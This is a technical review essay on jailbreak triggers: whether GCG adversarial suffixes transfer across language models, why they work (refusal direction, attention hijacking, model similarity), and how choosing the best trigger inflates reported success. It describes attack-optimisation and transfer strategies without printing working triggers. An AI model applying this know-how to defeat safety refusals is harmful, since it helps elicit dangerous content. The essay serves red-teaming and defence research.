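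In preference optimisation, the preferred reply to a harmful request may be a refusal and the rejected reply an answer that complies. Supervised fine-tuning on good replies shows the model only the refusal, while preference optimisation also trains it against the compliant answer. Preference optimisation usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison is between models that went through both stages and models that stopped after the first.

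### The re-test on 13 open models

Six of the 13 models, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation. The other seven were the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B. Meade and colleagues took the three source sets that had worked in 2023 (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos) and optimised three triggers on each, with 25 training prompts. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier, to label replies as harmful or harmless.

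They measured transfer on the same 25 prompts that the search had used, so only the model was new. This made their test easier than the 2023 one in one respect, but they also made it harder by drawing the prompts from the more varied subset of AdvBench.

The triggers worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat for two of the three source sets, and on Guanaco-7B when the sources were Vicuna models. They had almost no effect on the preference-optimised families. The average ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and the newer Starling model. These three models gave no harmful replies to the AdvBench prompts without a trigger, so a zero average means they gave none with a trigger either. Each source set had 75 tests, from three triggers and 25 prompts. If the true success rate were 4%, 75 independent tests would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, so the data rule out substantial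 but not occasional transfer.

To test whether triggers from weakly trained source models are too weak for well-trained targets, the team ran searches on the preference-optimised models themselves. They used six single models and three same-family pairs, again with three triggers each. None of these source sets produced triggers that worked consistently on other models. Triggers from Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although the two models share a developer, a tokenizer and a training recipe.

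The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. It was later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, which avoids the ambiguous word "universal". The figures here come from the 2024 version.

### Models that learned to refuse from examples

For a closer comparison, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned their own models from the Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no chat training. They trained DistilLlama2-7B on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies to user conversations, Saferpaca-7B on 20,000 general instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and SelfAlign-7B on replies that a base model had generated under a short list of written principles.

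Without triggers, these models look safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on AdvBench and the average over five sets of harmful prompts, including AdvBench.

| Model | Training | AdvBench | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning only | 0.0 | 0.2 |
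| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning only | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning only | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning only | 8.0 | 12.0 |

On this measure DistilLlama2-7B is safer than Starling-7B-β, but the order reverses under direct attack. GCG reached a high ΔASR on DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and Vicuna-7B within its first few steps, while its progress on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β was slow and varied widely between seeds. DistilLlama2-7B had learned to copy Llama2-7B-Chat's refusals but had not acquired its resistance to triggers, a difference that tests using only ordinary harmful prompts would have missed.

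Transfer followed the same pattern. Meade and colleagues had 63 triggers, three from each of 21 source sets, and for each target they reported the source set that transferred best. Even so, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β showed almost no transfer, while Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B showed a lot. Taking the best of about 20 source sets makes transfer to every target look stronger, so the near-zero results are more convincing than the high ones. Meade and colleagues regard a ΔASR of about 20% as substantial transfer, given that most of their triggers reached 50% or less on their own source models.

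Triggers from the fine-tuned models also carried over to new prompts. On all four models the team examined most closely, ΔASR was higher on 25 unseen AdvBench prompts than on the 25 training prompts. That probably reflects which prompts fell into which half, since there is no obvious reason why a trigger should work better on prompts it was not optimised for. Success was nearly as high on sets about hate speech, controversial topics and a mixture of crimes. It was lower on Q-Harm, a sample of 100 prompts from an older collection of conversations. At least part of that gap may come from the prompts, because one of the three examples the paper prints from Q-Harm is an ordinary geography question, to which no sensible reply would be harmful.

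Triggers made for a single prompt can also work on new prompts. *AnchorRep* tested 15 single-prompt triggers from five source models on other prompts. Those with a final loss of 1.5 or more succeeded 71% of the time, and those with a low loss succeeded 46% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting in the triggers that were optimised for longer. In another result, triggers from searches of only ten steps succeeded on 30% of new prompts on Mistral. Ten steps can replace at most ten tokens, so some of that 30% may be requests that Mistral would have answered without a trigger.

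### Failed search and failed transfer

A trigger that never worked on its source model cannot tell us much about transfer. Let s be the share of prompts on which a trigger works on the source model, t the share of those on which it also works on the target, and u its success rate on the target for the remaining prompts. Then

success on target = s × t + (1 − s) × u.

A low result can come from a small s, which is a failed search, or from a small t, which is failed transfer.

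Meade and colleagues stopped every search within 24 hours, and some had made no progress by then. The triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat had an average ΔASR of 4.0 on that model. Two of the three triggers produced no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on about 3 of its 25 prompts. Even if that success had transferred perfectly to Llama2-7B-Chat, the average there would have been 4%. The failure to transfer from 13B to 7B is therefore almost entirely due to the failed searches on 13B.

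The failure in the other direction is better evidence, because searches on Llama2-7B-Chat do sometimes find triggers that work on that model. In a separate replication of the 2023 experiments, the team's triggers for this model worked on it for an average of 50% of training prompts and 38% of new ones, though the judge only checked for refusal phrases.

There is little doubt that triggers from Vicuna models transfer poorly, because GCG succeeds on Vicuna-7B quickly and on most prompts. If s is 80% and success on Llama2-7B-Chat is below 4%, then t is below 5%. The central finding, that triggers from these source sets do not transfer to the preference-optimised open models, doesn't depend on the searches that failed.

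The difference between a failed search and a failed transfer doesn't matter to an attacker with one day of computing time, because the outcome is the same. Meade and colleagues argue that their 24-hour runs already exceed an average attacker's compute budget. But only triggers that worked on the source model help show whether two models share a weakness.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' results mostly agree for the models tested in both. Meade and colleagues repeated the search with four source models under the 2023 conditions, including the 388 test prompts, and got similar success rates on the four open models they checked. Their rates on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat were higher than the original ones. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5.

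Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4, where Zou and colleagues had reported about 30%. OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime, since Zou and colleagues used a version from March 2023 and warned OpenAI before publishing. Meade and colleagues kept commercial models out of their main analysis because an outsider can't tell whether a model is robust, has been patched, or has a filter in front of it.

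The replication also shows how much reporting only one run can affect the stated success rate. Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate on new prompts when attacking Llama2-7B-Chat directly. In the replication, the best of three triggers reached 60%, and the average was 38% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Meade and colleagues say that triggers which transfer to preference-optimised models may exist. Their claim is about whether transfer is reliable, meaning that most GCG runs succeed, and consistent, meaning that a trigger works on most other models. The 2023 results don't meet that standard and were not designed to test it. They cover three triggers in total, and few of the target models are preference-optimised open models. They do show that a trigger found without access to a commercial model can sometimes work on it, and an attacker needs only one such trigger.

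### Does preference optimisation explain the difference?

GPT-3.5 does not fit the idea that preference optimisation blocks transfer. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, yet it had the highest single-trigger success rate of any commercial model in 2023, and the result replicated. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. OpenChat-3.5-7B does not fit either, because few triggers transferred to it even though Meade and colleagues count it among the models without preference optimisation.

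The contrast also confounds the training method with the amount of training. Llama2-7B-Chat and DistilLlama2-7B share a base model, but Meta put far more data and effort into the first than an academic team did into the second. To isolate the effect of the method, a study could compare the same model before and after preference optimisation.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran GCG directly on such a series, with no transfer involved. Tulu 3 is an open 8B model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. On 200 harmful requests, GCG succeeded 100% of the time against the base model, 31% after fine-tuning, 52% after DPO and 54% after the last stage. The fine-tuned model was the most robust of the four, the opposite of what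 the earlier contrast would predict. The stages ranked in the same order under two other attacks, one using a language model to rewrite the request and the other using ready-made templates.

These searches tried only 1,280 candidates (ten steps of 128), about 0.5% of the number in a full 2023 search. They therefore show which version stops refusing soonest, and a longer search might rank the versions differently. Still, in the 2024 re-test the fine-tuned models also stopped refusing within a few steps, so the two results do conflict.

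A second comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. This extra training raised the success rate of GCG's gibberish triggers from 36% to 67% of requests, but lowered that of the persuasive rewriting attack from 98% to 75%.

So the six preference-optimised models in the 2024 re-test seem to have been robust because of how their developers trained them, the data they used, or both. Knowing only that a model is preference-optimised does not seem to be enough to predict its resistance. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) look for better predictors.

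### Tests on newer models

Several papers on newer models do not test transfer, although they may appear to. For example, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the search directly on the model it attacked, gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench prompts and 12.3% of a set of harmful programming requests, against a baseline near zero. The search scored 20,000 candidates per prompt, about 8% of the 2023 number, so the low success rates may be due as much to the smaller search as to the model. The paper says transfer "remains weak" in current versions of GCG, but leaves testing it to future work.

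The phrase "transfer learning" causes similar confusion. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues use a trigger from one search as the starting point for another. A version that recycles triggers this way raised the success rate on test prompts for Llama2-7B-Chat from 19.5% to 39.0%. But the second search runs on the model under attack, so that model is a source model and the result isn't transfer.

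In transfer tests, triggers have worked most clearly between closely related models. *RouteHijack* (2026) attacks mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, and reports a baseline ASR without the trigger for every target. A trigger optimised on the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised the ASR on its reasoning version from 0.6% to 27.8%. A trigger from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct raised the ASR on notux-8x7b, a variant further trained with DPO, from 23.9% to 41.7%. On a programming variant of an older Qwen model, the ASR with the trigger was 95.9%, but the baseline was already 88.9%.

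Attacks can transfer less well between models that share only a brand name. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) evolved attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and tested each set on the other three. The attacks combined strategies and text encodings and were not token triggers. They succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on the generation they had evolved against and 1% to 8% on the others, with the lowest rates on Gemma 4. Attacks may transfer much better among the models in *RouteHijack* because those are mostly variants of one another, whereas each Gemma generation is a new model.

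*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that GCG triggers optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model. An attack counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly. When another language model kept rewriting the injected text in response to the target's replies, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 45% on Qwen3-4B. However, the attacker's instruction was hidden in a document that the agent read. This is a different task from overcoming a refusal, and developers may train models against hidden instructions separately.

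Two other results are higher but harder to interpret. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG triggers succeeded on 9% of prompts on Llama-2, their source model, and on 15.5% and 17% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Triggers can succeed more often on a target than on their source if the target complies more often to begin with, and GPT-4 answered 8% of the 2023 requests without any trigger. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 15% on Qwen3-8B. They identify the source model as the DPO version of Tulu 3 in their text but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results table, so it is unclear whether the triggers transferred between model families or within one.

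The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from *SALSA* (2026), whose method learned to generate triggers from examples optimised on other models. The paper reports 100% success on three recent open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the three belong to model families that supplied none of the examples.

Attacks written by people transfer much better than GCG triggers do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) collected successful attacks from a public competition and replayed 2,679 of them on 15 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most robust models in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models and never on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks therefore transferred easily from robust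 models to weak ones and hardly at all in the other direction. GCG users can't easily take advantage of this, because GCG's searches tend to fail on robust models. Instead, they have mostly optimised triggers on small open models and hoped they would transfer to stronger ones.

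## Why a trigger works on some models and fails on others

If the same trigger works on one model and fails on another, the two models must process it differently. Researchers have looked for the difference in the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for every token at each layer. The activations at the end of the prompt matter most, because the model generates the first word of its reply from them.

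### The refusal direction

To find a model's refusal direction, researchers average its activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones:

v = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024. They found that subtracting v from a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and that adding v makes it refuse harmless ones. Each layer has its own v, and Ball and colleagues, who use the measure to study triggers, take the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

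The direction doesn't depend much on the examples used to compute it. *AnchorRep* computes a version from 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates, and compares versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On Llama-3-8B, repeat runs had an average similarity of 0.995. The lowest similarity between any two versions was 0.85, when both the number of templates and their wording changed.

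Let a be the activation at the end of a harmful prompt, and a′ the activation at the same point once a trigger follows the request. Ball and colleagues define three measures:

- **Refusal connectivity** is a · v, which is how far the prompt alone points along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is a · v − a′ · v, which is how far the trigger moves the activation back along that direction.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v, which is how far the trigger moves the activation sideways.

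Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose v is (1, 0), the prompt's activation is (3.5, 1), and adding a trigger changes it to (1.5, 2). The refusal connectivity is 3.5, the push is 2 and the sideways shift is 1. A trigger that changed the activation to (3.5, 6) would move it further, but its push would be 0.

### What predicts success within one model

Ball and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful prompts, 100 times per prompt with different seeds, on each of four models. They then tried each of the 10,000 triggers on the 99 prompts it was not made for, which gives

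100 prompts × 100 triggers × 99 other prompts = 990,000 pairs per model.

They call success on these pairs "intra-model transfer", but the source and target are the same model, so the main experiment measures universality.

To find out which measures predict success, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + smaller terms

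Here p is the probability that a trigger works on a prompt. The smaller terms are products of the three measures, and the regression also includes a separate baseline for each prompt and each trigger. Each measure is in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 1.06 means that increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^1.06, or 2.9. A coefficient of 3.61 means that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds by 37.

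The last three columns below convert the published coefficients into probabilities, for a pair that is average in every other respect.

| Model | Connectivity | Push | Shift | Success at average push | One SD more push | Two SDs more push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 2.9% | 39% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.7% | 18% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.06% | 2.1% | 44% |
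| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

On each of the four models, push raises the odds that a trigger works, and on three of them it has the largest coefficient. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a trigger with push two standard deviations above average works almost half the time, while a trigger one standard deviation above average hardly ever works.

The sideways shift is harder to interpret. Its coefficient is positive on every model when it is the only predictor, but turns negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 when the regression also includes push. Triggers that push hard probably also move activations sideways, so the shift's coefficient partly reflects the effect of push when push is left out.

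Vicuna's connectivity coefficient may be large because the regression includes all 100 prompts, even the harmful ones that Vicuna answers without any trigger. Prompts with low connectivity may look vulnerable to triggers when Vicuna would have answered them anyway. Using only prompts that the model refuses without a trigger would remove this problem.

A trigger's success depends much less on how similar a new request is in meaning to the one it was made for. Ball and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity, using both the model's own activations and a separate sentence-embedding model. The coefficients were positive but mostly small, from 0.04 to 0.65, and similarity explained less than 5% of the variance in every case.

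Push is measured on the model under attack just before it replies, so the finding is nearly the same as the claim that triggers work when they make the model less likely to refuse. It usefully locates the effect inside the model, but it does not explain why the same string produces a large push on one model and a small one on another. Using push to predict transfer to a closed model would also require that model's activations, which outsiders don't have.

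Other kinds of attack may work through the same internal change. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and used it to make quite different classes less effective.

### The test between two models

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations of trigger and prompt in each direction. Triggers from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than triggers from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. For Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for push, −1.26 for connectivity and 0.53 for the sideways shift, similar to those within Qwen. For Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measure significantly predicted success, probably because hardly any triggers worked.

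Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But the asymmetry could come entirely from how easy each target is to attack, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own triggers and Llama 3.2 the hardest. A study would have to compare triggers from several source models on the same target to show that searching on a robust model produces better triggers.

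They also ran two experiments to test whether the correlations reflect causes. In one, they rephrased the prompts and found that versions with higher connectivity were slightly harder to attack. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity explained about 1% of the variation on Qwen and 3% on Llama 3.2.

In the other, they changed the search objective on Llama 3.2 to reward push as well as a low token-forcing loss. The best of six settings raised the ASR from 1.4% to 2.1%, and two of the six lowered it. A similar reward for sideways shift raised the ASR from 1.45% to 2.65% (from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts), again at the best of six settings. Push and shift seem to have some causal effect, but the triggers found this way still failed about 98% of the time. Both versions of the search ran on the model under attack, so neither result shows that a higher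 push on a source model improves transfer.

### Similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether attacks transfer more predictably between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They studied 20 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Two models' activations are not directly comparable, because the lists can have different lengths and the same entry can mean different things. Angell and colleagues therefore compared neighbourhoods. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and found, for every instruction, the 100 others with the closest activations. Each instruction then has 100 links to its neighbours, and the similarity of two models is

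similarity = links that both models have / links that at least one model has

If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50 / 150 = 0.33. Models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour by chance and score 0.005. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires 67 shared neighbours out of 100.

The attacks applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial prompts, and every model generated ten responses to each prompt. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average score of its ten responses there, and it succeeded on the target model if the highest-scoring of the ten responses scored at least 0.5. This definition of success is generous because one harmful response in ten is enough.

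The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well a trigger's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. AUROC was always high for very similar models, but ranged from low to high for dissimilar ones. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

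Similar models often belong to the same family, and may share training data or be distilled from one another (trained to imitate another model's outputs). Neighbour overlap might therefore be a proxy for shared ancestry. The 380 pairs also provide only 190 distinct values from 20 models, because Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair. This averaging hides any asymmetry like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

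### A high AUROC with a low success rate

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = P(source strength of a success > source strength of a failure) + ½ P(the two are equal)

A value of 0.5 means source strength predicts success no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means every success was stronger on the source than every failure. The value doesn't measure how many successes there were.

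Suppose someone tests 1,000 attack prompts. On the source model, 100 are strong and 900 are weak, and all prompts within each group are equally strong. On the target model only five succeed, all from the strong group. Each success outranks the 900 weak failures and ties with the 95 strong ones, so

AUROC = (900 + ½ × 95) / 995 = 0.95.

That is an excellent score, yet only 5% of the strong prompts transferred and the ASR on the target was 0.5%. In this example, source strength is good for finding prompts that won't transfer but much less useful for finding ones that will. When asked in the talk whether newer models resisted the attacks, Angell said the success rates were "actually pretty low". If a target never complies, AUROC is undefined because there are no successes to rank.

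### Making two models more similar

A correlation between similarity and transfer can't show that one causes the other, so Angell and colleagues trained three source models to imitate target models from other families on harmless prompts. Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59.

Transfer also rose. In the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, those that were strong on the source model had a higher average success on the target after the training than before it. No prompt can have become more effective against the target, because the prompts and the target model stayed the same. The training changed only which prompts counted as strong on the source. In the talk, Angell gave the example of Qwen-2.5 7B, which used to comply with a well-known role-play prompt that Llama-3.1 8B refuses. After learning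 to imitate Llama, Qwen mostly refused it as well. That prompt then drops out of the strong set, which raises the measured transfer rate. The training therefore makes the imitating model a better guide to its target, which is useful to an attacker.

The test with new GCG triggers is stronger causal evidence. In all three pairs, triggers optimised on the source model after imitation training transferred better than triggers optimised on it before. The gain was marginal for the smallest pair and around 50% or more for the larger ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the increased similarity caused the gain or whether any further training would have helped. Training the same source model to imitate an unrelated third model would have distinguished between these explanations.

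An audience member at the talk raised a more basic objection. A model would represent harmless prompts in nearly the same way before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass, so a correlation is more impressive, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. The objection seems right to me about prediction, since similarity on harmless text can't be enough to tell whether an attack will succeed on a given target.

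### How a trigger crowds out the request

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines an earlier stage of processing. Attention is the operation that carries information from one token to later ones. In a chat model, a few template tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the model has to gather what it needs from the message into those tokens before it starts to answer.

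Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG triggers on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. When they blocked attention from the trigger to the template tokens, nearly all the successful attacks failed, even if they made the reply begin with an agreeable word. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

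They then measured how much of that attention output comes from the trigger:

trigger's share = (trigger's contribution · total output) / |total output|²

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG triggers had about 1.5 times the share of other added text, including random strings and handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's share shrank. Across 350 triggers, the correlation between a trigger's share and its universality was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

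Two interventions support the view that attention to the trigger helps cause attacks to succeed. Rewarding this attention during the search raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens cut the attack success rate on a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most about 2 percentage points.

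This account fits well with the refusal direction. If the trigger crowds out the request, the activation before the reply contains less of what made the prompt look harmful, which would appear as a push away from the refusal direction. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied universality, not transfer. Under their account, a universal trigger should transfer only if it also dominates the template tokens on the target model, which has its own attention weights and often a different template.

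### Triggers as substitutes for meaningful text

Subhash and colleagues offer a geometric account of triggers that make a model generate a certain kind of text. They suggest that the model treats such a trigger as if it were a meaningful passage on the same subject. To test this on GPT-2, they averaged the final-layer activations of each trigger and of several groups of sentences, then used UMAP to reduce each average from 768 dimensions to fewer. The triggers lay closest to the text that the search had optimized them to produce and to other text with a similar meaning.

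The evidence is thin because it covers triggers on only three topics. The triggers also contain recognisable words related to those topics, so we would expect some closeness even without a search. UMAP can also distort distances, as Subhash and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the triggers, on vaccination and the shape of the Earth, lay close to sentences on both sides of the argument and sometimes produced text for the wrong side, so they seem to have captured the topic better than the opinion.

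If this account is right, triggers should transfer between models that place the same tokens near the same meaning. Subhash and colleagues observed transfer among models that use the same tokenisation method, which fits the account but could have other causes. It is also unclear how the account would apply to refusals, where the trigger has to change whether the model answers without changing the subject of the request.

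### The failure between Llama 2 models

Meade and colleagues reported that triggers failed to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat. Any explanation based on similarity has trouble accounting for this, because the two models are so closely related. Angell and colleagues had no Llama 2 models among their 20, so the neighbour overlap of this pair is unknown, but it is probably high. Different tokenizers or chat templates can't explain the failure either, because the two models use the same ones.

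The triggers' weakness on the 13B source model is enough to explain why they failed to transfer to the 7B model. Similarity between models is only supposed to help attacks that are strong on the source. Reusing published triggers carries the same risk. The forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* reports an initial ASR of about 3% on Vicuna-13B with existing GCG triggers. The researchers later said they had relied too much on the claim that such triggers transfer.

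For triggers from the 7B model, which do sometimes work on that model, the kind of attack text may matter more. Most of the evidence on similarity comes from a fixed set of strategies, including role-play and encoded requests. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the final version of the study by Angell and colleagues, reports that persona-style attacks transfer far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. GCG fits a trigger to one model token by token, so its gibberish triggers may also depend on that model's quirks.

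*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found a more extreme version of this contrast. Attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations worked on that model and failed on others, while attacks on the inputs of models that read both images and text did transfer. A trigger falls between these two cases because any model can read it as ordinary input, but the search chooses it using one model's gradients. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against triggers, found that triggers transferred much less well even between a model and a version of it fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

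Gibberish can still transfer within a model family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, triggers from Qwen3-4B that had worked on that model also succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, which is almost 60 times the size. Those attacks did not have to overcome a refusal, which may be why they transferred. Triggers can also transfer between families. *Snare* reports an ASR of 47% on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat for triggers from Llama-3-8B, which comes from a different developer.

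The two sets of results also measure different things. Meade and colleagues report a success rate, while Angell and colleagues report how well results on one model predict the ranking of attacks on another. With a success rate of 1%, the 75 tests per pair could easily produce no successes, even if source strength predicted exactly where the rare successes would occur.

Success depends steeply on push, which may explain how two similar models could still differ so sharply. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the coefficients of Ball and colleagues imply that success falls from 44% to 2% when a trigger's push drops from two standard deviations above average to one. If the 13B model responds similarly, a trigger from the 7B model could keep much of its push there and still almost never work. This is a conjecture, because Ball and colleagues tested Llama 2 only on its own triggers, but it would be easy to check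 by measuring the push of successful 7B triggers on the 13B model.

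## How choosing the best trigger inflates transfer results

A team that studies triggers usually ends up with many of them. Each random seed gives a different trigger, each step of a run gives another, and some teams run a separate search for every request. If the team picks which trigger to report by looking at the test results, the reported success rate will usually be higher than the same trigger would achieve on new prompts.

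### Four success rates from one set of triggers

Given K triggers and a set of test prompts, a team can report at least four different success rates:

- **Average:** the mean success rate of all K triggers, which is what to expect from a single run.
- **Chosen on validation data:** the test result of one trigger that the team picked using other prompts.
- **Best on the test set:** the highest test result among the K triggers.
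- **Any of K:** the share of test prompts on which at least one of the K triggers works.

Suppose ten triggers each have a true success rate of 30%, and the team tests each one independently on 50 prompts. The observed rates will scatter around 30% with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed rate will therefore be about

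30% + 1.54 × 6.5 points = 40%.

The winning trigger is no better than the other nine, and on new prompts it would drop back to 30%.

The any-of-K rate grows much faster. If four triggers each work on 30% of prompts, independently, the chance that all four fail on a prompt is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so at least one works 76% of the time. With ten triggers, at least one works 97% of the time. This is the right rate to use for an attacker who can try every trigger and recognise a success, but it takes up to K target calls per prompt and doesn't describe any single trigger.

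Triggers do differ in strength, so choosing among them has value. Suppose the ten true rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Adding the 6.5-point sampling error gives a total standard deviation of √(10² + 6.5²) = 11.9 points, and the best observed rate is now about 48%. Of its 18-point lead over the average, 10² / (10² + 6.5²), or 70%, reflects real strength and about 5 points are luck, so the trigger's true rate is about 43%.

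| Reported rate | All ten triggers equally good | True rates vary by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| Chosen on 50 validation prompts | 30% | 43% |
| Best on 50 test prompts | 40% | 48% |
| Any of ten | 97% | 97% |

The bias is the gap between the second and third rows. A larger test set reduces this bias but doesn't change the any-of-ten rate. With 388 prompts, the number used in the 2023 transfer test, the best of ten equally good triggers would have an observed rate of about 34%.

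### What correlation does

These calculations assume that each trigger succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, teams test every trigger on the same prompts, and some prompts are easier than others. Suppose every trigger works 50% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, but the any-of-four rate falls from 76% to 64%, and the best-of-ten rate falls from 40% to 39%.

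If every trigger works on the same 30% of prompts and fails on the rest, all four success rates are 30%. But four triggers that each work on a different 30% of prompts, with a little overlap, could together cover every prompt. An average of 30% is therefore compatible with an any-of-four rate anywhere from 30% to 100%.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) give enough figures in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* to compare three of the four rates on a single target, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. They made 50 triggers on Llama-3, one for each of 50 harmful requests, and tried all of them on 50 requests. Of the 2,500 attempts, 538 succeeded, an average of 21.5%. The trigger they had chosen using other requests succeeded on 54% of the requests. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the 50 triggers worked. They don't report the best trigger's rate on the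 test set, but it must lie between 54% and 88%.

All 50 triggers failed on 12% of the requests. If successes had been independent, with an average success rate of 21.5%, all 50 would have failed on fewer than 0.01% of requests. The failures were therefore heavily concentrated on certain requests.

### How the reporting rule can reverse a ranking

The same study shows that the choice between these rates can change which attack looks better. Its own attack, IRIS, adds a term to the search that penalises activation along the refusal direction. SCAV, an older attack, uses a classifier trained on the model's activations. Here both build on AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts and so produces readable text. Each attack produced 50 triggers on Llama-3, and the table gives their success on 50 new requests.

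| Target | Chosen trigger: IRIS | Chosen trigger: SCAV | Any of 50: IRIS | Any of 50: SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% | 86% | 92% |
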